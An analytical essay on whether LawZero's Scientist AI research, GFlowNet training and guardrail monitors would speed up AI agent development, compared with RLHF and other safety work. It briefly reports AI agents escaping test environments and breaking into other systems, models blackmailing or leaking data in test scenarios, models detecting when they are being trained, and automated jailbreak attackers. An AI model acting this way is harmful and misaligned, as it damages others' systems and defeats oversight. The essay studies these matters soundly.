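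Liu and colleagues also trained models to attack other models over several turns of conversation. This is probably the most agent-like task in this research, because the attacker has a goal, observes how its target responds and tries again. Averaged over three targets, the GFlowRL attacker succeeded on 82.5% of the requests in one benchmark and 79.5% in another, compared with 80.1% and 75.0% for the previous best attacker. Developers use such attackers to find weaknesses before release, so this application also has a safety benefit.

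None of these papers tested a general agent that works for hours on a computer. Mathematics and programming problems usually end with one answer that a program can check. The papers use the same general kind of training that companies use for agents, so the gains could carry over, but these experiments don't show that they do.

### How much of the GFlowNet is left?

Each of these changes made the training more like ordinary reinforcement learning, as we can see from the first training step. At that step, the model in training is identical to the original, so log π(y) and log π_ref(y) cancel out, and the estimate of log Z is β times the group's average score. The brackets of the penalty then contain only β times the difference between the average score and the answer's own score.

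Suppose the model writes four answers and only one is right. The average score is 0.25, so the right answer gets an upward push of 0.75 and each wrong answer gets a downward push of 0.25. Ordinary reinforcement learning with a group average produces the same pushes, and GRPO only rescales them. The methods differ in later steps. As the right answer becomes more likely, the log π(y) term grows and weakens the push, until the model reaches the target distribution. Ordinary methods often include a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which has a similar effect. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work showing that reinforcement learning with this penalty amounts to a form of amortized inference.

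Some of GFlowRL's improvement also came from limiting the effect of extreme answers on each update, a precaution that Liu and colleagues took from established reinforcement-learning methods. Without this limit, the 7-billion-parameter model's average fell from 40.9% to 37.0%, a drop equal to nearly half of its lead over GRPO.

The phrase "in proportion to reward" can also mislead here. Suppose a model gets a problem right 10% of the time, and a right answer scores one point more than a wrong one. If β is 3, the model would answer correctly about 69% of the time under the target distribution. Zhu and colleagues set β to 15, which raises this to more than 99.99%. FlowRL and GFlowRL also divide each answer's log-probability by its length. For answers of 1,000 tokens, this has the same effect on the target as multiplying β by 1,000.

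In theory, then, both methods train a model to produce almost only the highest-scoring answers, though in practice training stops long before that point. The variety they preserve is among equally good answers. This helps agent builders, because a model that can solve a problem in several ways explores better. It provides much less of the caution that Bengio and colleagues want from sampling. That caution depends on keeping theories that are somewhat less likely but might still be true.

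### From citation to adoption

Citations alone are weak evidence of spillover. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues cite Hu and colleagues when they describe the Explainer, but this shows only that LawZero knows the work in its own field.

Academic reuse is well established. *Rooted Absorbed Prefix Trajectory Balance with Submodular Replay for GFlowNet Training* (2026) follows Hu and colleagues in turning a language model into a GFlowNet that, at each step, either adds a word or stops. *f-Trajectory Balance* offers a family of training penalties for GFlowNets and language models. *Rethinking GFlowNet Training* (2026) lists it among papers from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, along with a GFlowNet method for red-teaming language models. FlowRL and GFlowRL show that the research has also spread to groups with no stated connection to Mila.

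Microsoft's involvement is the strongest sign of commercial interest, but Liu and colleagues trained openly available Qwen and DeepSeek models for a research paper, not a Microsoft product. None of these papers reports that amortized inference was used to train a released model. AI companies keep many details of their training secret, so this is weak evidence that it hasn't happened.

The closest candidate is Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025. Liu and colleagues classify its training method, a form of mirror descent, as ordinary reward maximization. Yet in each round of mirror descent with the usual penalty, the target is the model's current probabilities multiplied by an exponential of the score, which is the same kind of target that trajectory balance uses. The updated model then becomes the starting point for the next round.

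Repeating this works like raising the exponent. Suppose a model solves a problem 1% of the time, a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and β is 1. After one exact round, the model would solve the problem about 2.7% of the time, and after ten, about 99.6%. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) proves that the gap to perfect performance shrinks at least in proportion to the number of rounds.

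Moonshot has released a model whose training target is closely related to that of GFlowNets. Nothing in these papers suggests that Moonshot took the idea from GFlowNets, and the same target follows directly from reinforcement learning with a penalty for changing the model. If agent builders can arrive at much the same mathematics on their own, Bengio's group deserves less credit or blame for it.

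### The part that has not scaled

Bengio and colleagues cautioned in 2025 that these methods were untested at scale, and this still seems true for causal theories. By then, GFlowNets had sampled causal models approximately in proportion to their posterior probability, but only models with descriptions short enough for a comparatively small network to generate.

Researchers have since used trajectory balance to make a model with 235 billion parameters better at getting results, but its use for inferring theories remains unproven at that size. The method scaled first in this application because results are easier to check. A program can instantly check the answer to a mathematics problem, but a theory about the causes of a disease has no answer key, and scoring it requires working out how well it predicts all the relevant data.

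This order of events supports the worry about spillover from general inference methods. It also suggests that LawZero's next advances may be less useful to agent builders than the earlier ones. LawZero still needs good ways to score theories and to search among long ones. A company that can check its agent's answers automatically can train it on mathematics or code without either, though both could help an agent meant to do scientific research.

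## Would agent builders adopt the work, and would they get there without it?

A better method speeds up the development of agents only if the companies that build agents use it (premise 3) and would not have found it just as soon themselves (premise 4). Few methods are likely to satisfy both premises, because the methods companies can most easily adopt resemble what they already do, and companies are most likely to discover those on their own.

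### What a company would have to change

Bengio told 80,000 Hours in April 2026 that only the training objective and the way data is presented to the network are new in his Scientist AI design. The network could still be a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, and developers could train it with the usual algorithms. If researchers found a way to give language models better memory, or to let them keep learning after release, Scientist AI could use that too. Bengio therefore doesn't expect it to cost significantly more to train.

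Companies could also train predictors on the logs their agents have already produced. A predictor can learn the effects of clicking from a log of which button an agent clicked and what happened next, regardless of which agent it was or whether it did its job well. Wiblin had worried that a predictor trained mostly on text would be clumsy at practical tasks such as using a web page, and these logs would help with that.

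Wiblin estimated that a company would need about twice the computing power to add the guardrail, because it would train its agent as before and then train a second, equally capable model to check it. Bengio called this "roughly right", although earlier in the interview he had said that a guardrail needs less computing power because it specializes in predicting harm. In 2025 he was stricter, saying that the guardrail must be "at least as smart" as the agent it monitors, according to TRT World. A company that already monitors its agents with a full-sized language model uses a similar amount of computing power, so switching to the guardrail would add little.

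Bengio also expects his design to be more capable than a standard model trained with the same data and computing power. One reason is that it has to break its reasoning into statements that can be checked, as in a mathematical proof. The other is that it learns causes, which stay the same when circumstances change. Suppose the online shop's checkout slows down every December because of a big sale. If the shop moves the sale to June, a model that has learned that heavy traffic slows the checkout can predict the June slowdown, while one that has learned only the December pattern will miss it. LawZero still has to build the system to test whether Bengio is right.

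The biggest obstacle to switching is reinforcement learning. Companies rely on it to make their agents good at long tasks, but Bengio's design rules it out for the Predictor. To get the mathematical guarantees, a company would also have to train a new model from scratch, which would cost billions of dollars at the scale of the leading models.

Adopting part of the design would be much cheaper for a company than adopting all of it. A company could use the labelled data and keep its reinforcement learning, losing the safety guarantees but keeping any gain in accuracy. Companies therefore have more reason to adopt pieces of the program than the whole, which is bad for LawZero's plan and makes premise 3 more plausible.

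### Why companies might ignore it

Wiblin doubted that the design would be more capable, because he thought companies would already be putting more money and people into it if it were. Bengio answered that the companies didn't really understand what he was doing, and that this was partly his own fault because he hadn't yet published the mathematics. He and his colleagues published it in July 2026, so that explanation is now weaker. But a few months is a short time for a company to study a new theory and change its plans, and companies don't announce every experiment.

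If Wiblin's argument held without exception, nobody outside the large companies could ever discover anything useful. It is strongest against ideas that take little time and computing power to test. A company with a large research staff can quickly try a new data format on a small model, so if labelled data gave a big advantage, somebody there might well have noticed. The argument is much weaker against methods that need years of theoretical work before anyone can test them.

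Bengio's other explanation is that companies lack attention rather than money. After talking with people inside them, he concluded that they put all their effort into small changes to the current recipe because they are worried about keeping up with competitors. A different recipe would also require new code and people to write it. Wiblin feared that companies might be too busy to consider even very good experimental results, and Bengio shared the concern. If they are right, companies may overlook useful methods, which makes spillover less likely.

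Wiblin pointed out that a company that is losing has different incentives from one that is winning. Suppose that a company loses three months of progress by trying the new method, which has a one in ten chance of working and would gain the company twelve months if it did. On average, a company that tries it loses 1.8 months. A company that is six months ahead has little reason to try, because failure would halve its lead. A company that is six months behind will stay behind if it does what everyone else does, but with the new method it has a 10% chance of ending up three months ahead. If most of the profit goes to the leader, the gamble makes sense for the company that is behind. If the method worked, the other companies would soon copy it.

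Bengio found this plausible, but Wiblin could not think of an obvious candidate. Bengio then suggested that a coalition of countries might fund a safer kind of AI that could overtake current methods. In September, Canada and Germany agreed to fund LawZero, so two governments have taken this risk before any trailing AI company has. Their ministers spoke about national sovereignty and industry as well as safety, and would presumably welcome it if the work also made AI more capable.

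If companies adopt any of this work, they will probably adopt the guardrail first. Bengio calls it an add-on that doesn't require a big overhaul of existing systems. He expects early versions to sell best in fields such as banking and the military, where an unreliable agent can do serious damage. Demand may have grown since then, because AI agents have escaped from their test environments and broken into other organizations' systems, as Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* mentions.

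A guardrail could speed up agent development even if companies learned nothing from how it works. A bank that refuses to give an agent access to its accounts might agree once a trusted guardrail checks every action. The agent's maker would gain a customer and have more money to spend on its next agent. The size of this effect depends on how many customers are holding back for safety reasons, and on whether more revenue would matter to companies that already have plenty of investors.

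### What is there to adopt?

Agent builders have very little to adopt so far. LawZero's *Research*, a list of the nonprofit's work, contains no code or model. The list is incomplete, since it omits the 2026 theory paper, so this isn't conclusive. Be Giant, a Canadian magazine, reported in November 2026 that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, which suggests that there is no finished system yet.

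The list includes one experiment, but it doesn't test Scientist AI. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues disturbed the internal activity of language models as they processed a particular sentence, either by switching off parts of it or by adding random noise. They then asked the models which sentence had been affected. Models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could easily tell, often with perfect accuracy. Since developers sometimes switch off parts of a network during training, a model might use such signals to notice that it is being trained. The result matters for safety, but it would not obviously help anyone build a better agent.

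The 2026 paper would be a difficult starting point for a company's engineers because Bengio and colleagues give no algorithm for contextualization, the step that separates claims from facts. To process the sentence "The minister denied it again on Tuesday," a program would have to work out which minister, what the minister denied and which Tuesday, and record that there had been an earlier denial. It would have to do this for an enormous amount of text, without introducing errors that the Predictor would then learn.

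Bengio told 80,000 Hours that engineers would classify whole sources, so people wouldn't need to judge each statement. They would treat a database of machine-checked proofs as fact and a discussion forum as a collection of claims. This is a practical way to decide what to trust, but engineers would still need a way to turn ordinary prose into separate statements.

LawZero planned to release a contextualization pipeline in the short term, along with a guardrail that would either be small or be fine-tuned from an existing open model. The pipeline would probably be the first result that agent builders could use directly. A company could run its own data through it, train a model on the output, and compare that model with its usual one, without adopting any other part of the design.

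To persuade companies, LawZero also has to show that its method doesn't make models less capable. It plans to train models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. It will also fine-tune larger existing models and measure how their honesty and ability change.

The fine-tuning experiments have already run into a problem. According to Bengio, the benchmark scores of most open models fall after a little fine-tuning on any data, probably because their developers had trained them too closely to the tests. If a model lost four points after fine-tuning with LawZero's method but would have lost three after fine-tuning on ordinary text, the method would be responsible for only one. LawZero would need to run both versions to find this out, and a busy company might see only the four-point loss.

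These experiments are meant to change companies' minds. When he launched LawZero, Bengio said the point was to demonstrate the method so that donors, governments or AI companies would pay to train it at full scale. A convincing demonstration would remove the main obstacle to adoption, companies' lack of attention. So even if the chance of spillover is low today, it is likely to rise if the program goes well.

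### LawZero's money and the companies' money

LawZero started in June 2025 with about US$30 million from donors and a little over a dozen researchers. By April 2026 it had raised about US$35 million. The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand* also mentions a major grant from the Gates Foundation. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip company Nvidia had donated computing resources for training and evaluating parts of Scientist AI, but didn't say how much. Nvidia sells chips to almost everyone in the industry, so the gift isn't evidence that any agent builder wants the method.

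In September, LawZero (2026) announced up to CAD 300 million (a little over US$200 million) from Canada and Germany. The money will pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and dedicated computing infrastructure in Canada. Canada is providing CAD 150 million and Germany €100 million, according to the Polish broadcaster TVN24's report *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*. The full amount would be about six times what LawZero had raised by April.

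This should be enough for the first stage of the plan. Bengio thought that hundreds of millions of dollars would pay for a proof of concept, but that a full-scale model would cost billions. LawZero therefore can't build a competitor to the leading agents by itself. It can affect their development mainly by showing others what works.

In the April interview, Wiblin said that the leading companies were together spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and training. Even US$200 billion would be about a thousand times what Canada and Germany have promised LawZero. If money alone decided who made discoveries, the companies would make nearly all of them first, and LawZero would add almost nothing to what they would have found anyway.

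But most of that money pays for computers, and the companies direct most of their research at improving current methods. A small group can make a difference by working on something the large ones ignore, so LawZero's choice of problem matters more than the size of its budget. As a hypothetical example, adding 20 LawZero researchers to the 2,000 at companies working on reinforcement learning would increase the effort by 1%, while adding them to a problem that only five other people are working on would multiply the effort by five.

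LawZero also slows agent development if it employs researchers who would otherwise have joined agent companies. The effect is probably small, because LawZero looks for people who care about its mission, and many of them would have avoided those companies anyway.

### World models in industry

Large companies already invest in world models. Google DeepMind released Genie 3, and Meta released V-JEPA 2 and Code World Model, before LawZero published its 2026 design. World Labs, a start-up co-founded by Fei-Fei Li, develops models that generate three-dimensional spaces. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, left Meta to start AMI Labs, which develops world models as an alternative to language models. Google and Meta don't report their spending on this work separately, so it can't be compared exactly with LawZero's.

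In October 2026, LeCun and Randall Balestriero published a study in which they claim that a small model with good training data can form a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times larger. Cadot (2026) reported the result for the French technology site Numerama in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM*. The result would benefit LeCun's company and support an opinion he has long held.

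If the claim holds up, it affects premise 4 in two ways. It would mean other researchers are making progress on efficient world models without LawZero's help, which reduces LawZero's counterfactual contribution. It would also mean a group with a modest budget could build a very good predictor, which makes a breakthrough by LawZero more likely.

These companies mostly want to predict what happens in a physical or simulated space. A robot, for example, needs to know where a cup will go when pushed. LawZero wants probabilities for statements in ordinary language, such as "this drug is safe" or "this action will harm someone." The companies will probably solve the problems of robots and games without LawZero, but their work overlaps much less with the three distinctive parts of LawZero's design.

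| Part of the design | What companies already do | What they seem to neglect |
|---|---|---|
| Contextualized data | Train on proofs and program outputs that a computer has verified | Marking all other text as claims, and asking about the truth behind them |
| Explicit hypotheses | Train models to reason step by step before answering | Giving each step its own probability and averaging over rival explanations |
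| Posterior-seeking training | Reward correct answers and, in some research, honest confidence | Learning how likely each possible explanation is, instead of picking the best one |

**Contextualized data** would be the easiest part for companies to develop on their own. Bengio says the verified facts he wants to use are the same data companies already use to teach models to reason. Companies also have a commercial reason to label text by source, because it may protect their agents against prompt injection. If LawZero published nothing, some company might well develop a similar format, though perhaps only for the text its agents read while working and not for all its training data.

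**Explicit hypotheses** are close to the written reasoning, called chains of thought, that language models already produce. Bengio and colleagues compare their Explainer to chains of thought and cite earlier work on them. Their new step is to have the Predictor estimate the probability of each statement. Bengio argues that companies now reward reasoning that leads to a good answer, even if the steps are nonsense. But one bad step can ruin a long task, so companies have a strong interest in catching bad steps and are likely to find ways to check for them. They have less reason to keep several rival explanations when one has already led to the right answer.

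**Posterior-seeking training** looks like the most neglected part. Agent researchers have adopted GFlowNet methods mainly for tasks with checkable answers, and a company that sells coding agents can do without the harder work on causal theories. LawZero could be years ahead of everyone else in this area, but this is also the area where its results would be least useful for the agents that companies sell now.

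An agent that does scientific research is the most likely exception, because it has to decide which of several theories to test. Premises 3 and 4 could both hold for the same method here, because a company hoping to automate research would want the method and probably wouldn't have developed it yet.

### A rough estimate of the speed-up

We can combine adoption and counterfactual contribution in a simple formula:

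expected advance = chance of adoption × gain in speed × head start

The gain in speed is how much faster companies develop agents once they have the method. The head start is how many months earlier the method is discovered because of LawZero. If a method speeds up progress by 10% and companies get it nine months early, they do 9.9 months' worth of work in those nine months and end up 0.9 months ahead. If the chance that they adopt it is only 20%, the expected advance is 0.18 months, or about five days.

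| Example | Chance of adoption | Gain in speed | Head start | Expected advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest improvement | 20% | 10% | 9 months | About 5 days |
| Major breakthrough | 20% | 50% | 24 months | About 2.4 months |
| Easy to adopt but soon found anyway | 80% | 5% | 3 months | About 4 days |

These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. The last row shows that even a method most companies adopt would barely speed up agent development if they were about to find it themselves.

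The gain in speed matters most of the three inputs. Doubling any of them doubles the result, but the gain in speed is the least known and could vary the most. The chance of adoption is 20% in the first two rows, so it could be at most five times as high. A head start of much more than two years seems unlikely for a method that helps agents a lot, because so many people are looking for such a method. But the gain in speed could be 50% or zero. It could be zero even for a method that works well for LawZero, since better predictions don't always make a better agent, as the experiment by Che and colleagues showed.

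The head start is also very uncertain, and it depends partly on how quickly a company adopts outside methods compared with its own. Suppose LawZero publishes a method in January that a company would otherwise have found nine months later, in October. If the company needs six months to notice and adopt an outsider's method but only two to adopt its own, it starts using LawZero's version in July instead of its own in December. The head start is then five months rather than nine, and the expected advance in the first row falls from about five days to three.

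Averaging each input separately can also give the wrong answer, because the inputs depend on one another. Suppose two cases are equally likely. In the first, the method is obscure, with a 10% chance of adoption and a 10% gain, and others would have found it 24 months later. In the second, it is obviously useful, with a 50% chance of adoption and a 50% gain, but others would have found it only six months later. The expected advance is 0.24 months in the first case and 1.5 months in the second, for an average of 0.87 months. Averaging the inputs first gives 30% × 30% × 15 months, or 1.35 months, which is over 50% too high.

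The formula also assumes that the method speeds up all the work companies do while they have it. Many methods instead give agents a single improvement. A new data format, for example, might produce an agent as good as the one the company would otherwise have built a month later. Agents would then be a month ahead only until the time when somebody else would have found the same format. For such a method, the formula can make a temporary advance look lasting.

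The estimate could be too low if the method improves agents that do AI research. Better research agents would help companies find the next improvement sooner, and that improvement could produce still better research agents. A lead of a few days could then grow even after the head start ended. How much it grew would depend on whether the companies were short of ideas or of something that better predictions can't supply, such as computing power.

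LawZero's planned comparison of its own small models with ordinary ones could provide the first real evidence about the gain. It would have to measure how well the models work as agents, since higher accuracy on factual questions would be weak evidence of faster agent development. A large gain in a small model might also shrink at the scale companies care about, as GFlowRL's advantage did.

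## What happened when earlier safety research proved useful for capabilities?

Until LawZero runs that comparison, the best evidence on spillover comes from older safety research. The clearest case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which safety researchers developed to control AI systems and which later helped turn language models into popular products. Research on how language models work internally has had a smaller and less certain effect on capabilities, and research on making models resist attacks has had hardly any. Nobody seems to have counted how many safety projects helped capabilities, so we can use these cases to suggest what makes spillover likely, but not to estimate how often it happens.

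### Human feedback

People can easily recognize a good backflip, but writing down a reward for one is hard. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and asked which they preferred. They trained a network to give each clip a reward that fitted the answers, and trained the agent to earn that reward. If one clip's reward is a point higher than another's, the network predicts that people will prefer it about 73% of the time. The agents learned Atari games and simulated robot movements even though people judged less than 1% of the agents' behaviour. About an hour of human time was enough to teach complex new behaviours.

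In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI at the start of 2021, explained why he had worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). He expected simple human feedback to run into trouble when people could no longer judge an AI system's actions, and he wanted to study remedies, such as having other AI systems help people judge them. But most researchers he talked to before 2017 thought that training on expensive human judgments was impractical in any form, so he started by showing that it worked.

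*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI later applied the method to GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. OpenAI hired 40 contractors to write good answers and rank the model's own. It trained a reward model to predict the rankings, then used PPO to train GPT-3 to get high scores from the reward model. The contractors preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to the original GPT-3, even when InstructGPT had only 1.3 billion parameters. They preferred the full-sized InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% of the time if GPT-3's prompt included examples.

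The small InstructGPT model probably didn't contain more knowledge than GPT-3. GPT-3 was trained to continue web pages, so it often failed to do what people asked even when it could. Most of InstructGPT's training prompts came from OpenAI's customers, so the contractors rewarded the kind of work customers wanted. InstructGPT also gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on a test of common misconceptions, so the same training made the model both safer and easier to sell. The training lowered scores on some standard language tests, but Ouyang and colleagues greatly reduced this loss by mixing in some of the original training text.

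In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained in a similar way. The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users two months later.

### Did human feedback speed up AI?

In his 2023 defence, Christiano argued that RLHF was not yet important to companies' income, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, was baffled by this so soon after ChatGPT's success, because he thought RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3.

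Christiano answered that other differences mattered more. Anyone could chat with ChatGPT, whereas OpenAI had offered GPT-3 mainly to developers. The underlying model was also better, and the public hadn't noticed how much language models had improved. He thought a model trained on good sample conversations would have had much the same effect.

Comparing two other OpenAI models is close to a test of how much human feedback helps. The company trained text-davinci-002 on answers that human reviewers had rated highly, and text-davinci-003 with reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano had seen comparisons in which text-davinci-003 was only modestly better. This difference probably understates the value of human feedback, because text-davinci-002 had also learned from human ratings. OpenAI may also have used different data for the two models.

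Habryka later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which became notorious for hostile replies in February 2023. Another commenter had guessed that Microsoft trained it without RLHF. If so, Habryka argued, a company needed RLHF to make a chatbot it could sell. A third commenter thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly, since it repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not. All of them were guessing about Microsoft's training, so the example is weak evidence either way.

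Christiano's other main argument was that companies would have developed RLHF anyway once it became valuable. He thought John Schulman's team, which he believed had built ChatGPT, would have developed it or found something equally good. Habryka replied that Schulman was motivated by safety, and that the only other laboratory with its own RLHF system was Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded. Habryka overlooked DeepMind, which had presented Sparrow, a chatbot trained with human feedback, in September 2022. But DeepMind researchers had co-written the 2017 paper, so Sparrow isn't good evidence that an unconnected company would have developed RLHF.

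Another commenter objected that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's research could not have done much good either. Christiano answered that doing things sooner matters. He is right, but timing matters for the harm too. If his work brought the safety benefits forward by two years, it may have brought the commercial benefits forward too.

Habryka also recalled, though he said he might be misremembering, that Christiano once doubted RLHF could be a commercial bottleneck because companies would already have been working on it. Wiblin used a similar argument to doubt that Bengio's design would be more capable than existing models. If Habryka's memory is correct, the argument was a poor guide to the value of RLHF, and we should be careful about relying on it for LawZero.

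### How large was the speed-up?

Christiano guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI brought powerful AI forward by a few days. Habryka thought that the release of ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to investment in AI, partly by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. He put total investment at $200–500 billion, so this was an increase of 2–5%. Christiano was willing to accept that figure and guessed that the increase would bring artificial general intelligence forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year.

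Christiano estimated the speed-up from releasing ChatGPT at 1 to 4 weeks, including other effects. Habryka estimated it at 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought the new money would go more directly towards general intelligence than most AI spending. He also credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, which implies that RLHF caused a speed-up of at least 4 to 8 weeks.

These are guesses, and Christiano was judging his own work. But the two agreed that ChatGPT had sped up the field. They disagreed mainly about how much of the effect came from RLHF and whether it amounted to days or months.

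Both may have missed a later benefit. To use human feedback, companies had to learn how to run reinforcement learning on large language models. They now use reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards to train reasoning models and agents, and their experience with RLHF probably made this easier. However, Christiano argued that avoiding RLHF would only have postponed some of the progress, because people would have underestimated language models for longer and then caught up quickly when they realized their mistake. A commenter replied that people could also decide not to rush at that point.

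### Interpretability and new architectures

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out how a trained network computes its answers. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic described induction heads, parts of a transformer that look for an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict the word that followed it. If a story has mentioned "Mrs Okafor", an induction head makes the model more likely to predict "Okafor" the next time "Mrs" appears.

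The designers of H3, an alternative to the transformer, used this research. A transformer relies on attention, which compares every word with every other, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. H3 is based on state-space models, which keep a running summary of the text instead. These models need less computation for long texts but had been bad at looking up earlier details. To understand what they lacked, H3's designers sketched how two layers of attention could solve a look-up task, and credited Anthropic's paper for the idea.

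A later design called Hyena built on H3, and its designers also thanked interpretability researchers. Hazy Research's *Hyena Hierarchy* (2023) reported that larger Hyena models predicted text about as well as a standard transformer while using less computation.

*Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a forum post about the two designs, concluded that they probably wouldn't bring advanced AI forward by much, because neither seemed likely to replace the best existing architecture. Its author still became more worried about publishing interpretability research. A commenter on the post knew of no real capability advance from such research, and certainly none that had lasted as models grew, but found this only somewhat reassuring, because few advances of any kind last and one that did could have a very large effect.

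Mamba, a state-space design from late 2023, somewhat strengthens the case for spillover. Its designers tested it on a task based on induction heads, and companies including Nvidia and AI21 have since released language models that combine Mamba layers with attention. But researchers were using small look-up tasks to study networks before anyone described induction heads, so the designers of all three architectures could probably have found the same weakness without Anthropic's paper, even if it helped them. There is good evidence that interpretability influenced these designs, but only weak evidence that it sped up AI.

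### Resistance to attacks

Research on adversarial robustness has contributed much less to capabilities. An attacker can make an image classifier mistake a cat for a lorry by changing the photo's pixels too slightly for anyone to notice. The standard defence, adversarial training, generates such altered photos during training and teaches the classifier to label them correctly. This takes several times as much computing power as ordinary training and usually makes the classifier less accurate on unaltered photos, so a company that isn't worried about attackers has little reason to use it.

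*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared 63 adversarially trained image classifiers. Accuracy on ordinary photos had a −42% correlation with resistance to a standard attack, so the more accurate classifiers tended to be easier to fool. Some researchers have used milder forms of adversarial training to gain a little accuracy, but it has not become a common way to build more capable models.

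### Do safety scores rise with capability?

*Safetywashing* is mostly about language models. Ren and colleagues, many of them at the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, asked whether companies could present ordinary capability improvements as progress on safety.

They began with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled each benchmark to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the 12 scores that varied most between models:

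capability score of a model = sum over benchmarks of weight × rescaled score

If all the weights were equal, a model one standard deviation above average on every benchmark would score about 3.5. Llama-3 70B scored 4.58, and the smallest Qwen-1.5 model scored −7.56. This score alone accounted for about 71% of the variation between the chat models.

Finally, Ren and colleagues ranked the models by capability and by each safety measure, and calculated how well each safety ranking agreed with the capability ranking. A correlation of 100% means the order is identical, and −100% means it is reversed. They scored every safety measure so that higher was safer.

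| Safety measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics (ETHICS) | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81% |
| Resisting jailbreaks, in three tests | −28% to −43% |
| Not telling users what they want to hear | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons, in three fields | −81% to −88% |

About half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with capability. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

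Ren and colleagues compared models' calibration with their accuracy on the same questions, and the correlation depended on how they measured calibration. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a stated probability and what happened, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy among chat models. Root-mean-square calibration error, which measures only the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, had a correlation of 20.1%.

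This difference is easy to see with three imaginary models that always state the same confidence:

| Model | Right answers | Stated confidence | RMS calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 90% | 0 | 0.09 |
| B | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 |
| C | 90% | 100% | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Lower is better in the last two columns. Model B is perfectly calibrated but has a much worse Brier score than Model C, which is overconfident, because the Brier score also penalizes a model for not knowing the answer. A laboratory could therefore improve its Brier score just by training a more knowledgeable model.

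Ren and colleagues also found that chat models were worse calibrated than the base models, which had learned only to predict text. Their RMS error was 11.5% higher on average. Ordinary progress doesn't seem to produce good calibration automatically, so LawZero has more room to contribute something that companies would otherwise lack.

### Why correlation isn't spillover

These correlations compare finished models, so they don't show what happens to capability when somebody works on safety. Suppose three models of increasing size score 50, 60 and 70 on a capability test and 40, 55 and 70 on an ethics quiz. The correlation is 100%, because size raises both scores. If a researcher then trains the smallest model on the quiz until it scores 70, its capability score may well stay at 50.

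A low correlation doesn't rule out spillover either. In the earlier example of the 1,000 plans, a planner more than doubled the value of its choice by discounting uncertain estimates, even though its model had not become more accurate. Even if RMS calibration error is almost unrelated to accuracy across today's models, reducing it could still make agents better once somebody builds a planner that uses the model's uncertainty estimates.

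Comparing models can also hide the effect of a method that nearly all of them share. Every chat model in the main analysis had been fine-tuned to follow instructions, so the correlations among them can't show how much that fine-tuning contributed. To measure a safety method's spillover into agent capabilities, researchers would need to train the same model with and without the method and compare both versions as agents.

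Correlations are more useful for judging premise 4. If a safety property improves whenever companies train larger models, the companies will probably get it without the safety researchers' help, so the researchers deserve little credit or blame.

### Newer studies

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) partly confirmed the result with 53 models and 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with one another, though the correlation was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. Tests of whether models refuse harmful requests, or refuse too many harmless ones, were exceptions. The findings held for models released before and after October 2024, but none of the seven safety categories was calibration.

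The study also found that two benchmarks with the same scoring format, such as multiple choice, tended to correlate more strongly than two meant to measure the same thing. Some of the correlations in *Safetywashing* may therefore be due to shared scoring formats.

The results for agents look different. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that models with better scores on two knowledge tests completed more agent tasks, with a correlation of 0.60. But those models were more likely to blackmail someone or leak information in fictional scenarios, and were hardly any better at resisting jailbreaks. These two relationships changed when the study added newer models. *PropensityBench* (2025) similarly reported a correlation of only about 0.10 between a model's general capability and its tendency to avoid dangerous actions.

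Wang and colleagues also showed that small samples can mislead. Two of the safety benchmarks had a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but the correlation was 0.02 across 18 models. Ren and colleagues' estimate of 20% came from 26 chat models, so it is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −20% to 55%. Their finding that calibration is nearly independent of accuracy is plausible, but the exact figure deserves little weight.

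### What makes spillover likely?

RLHF made models more useful to paying customers straight away. Companies could add it after their usual training, and it cost little performance. Adversarial training did badly on performance and offered most customers little, while interpretability findings helped only people who were willing to design a new architecture. LawZero's methods can be scored in the same way:

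| Research | Value for products | Fit with existing training | Effect on performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | High | Good | Small loss, mostly avoidable |
| Interpretability findings | Indirect | Poor | No loss |
| Adversarial training | Low for most customers | Possible but expensive | Clear loss |
| Amortized inference | High where programs can check answers | Good | Gains, but small in the largest model tested |
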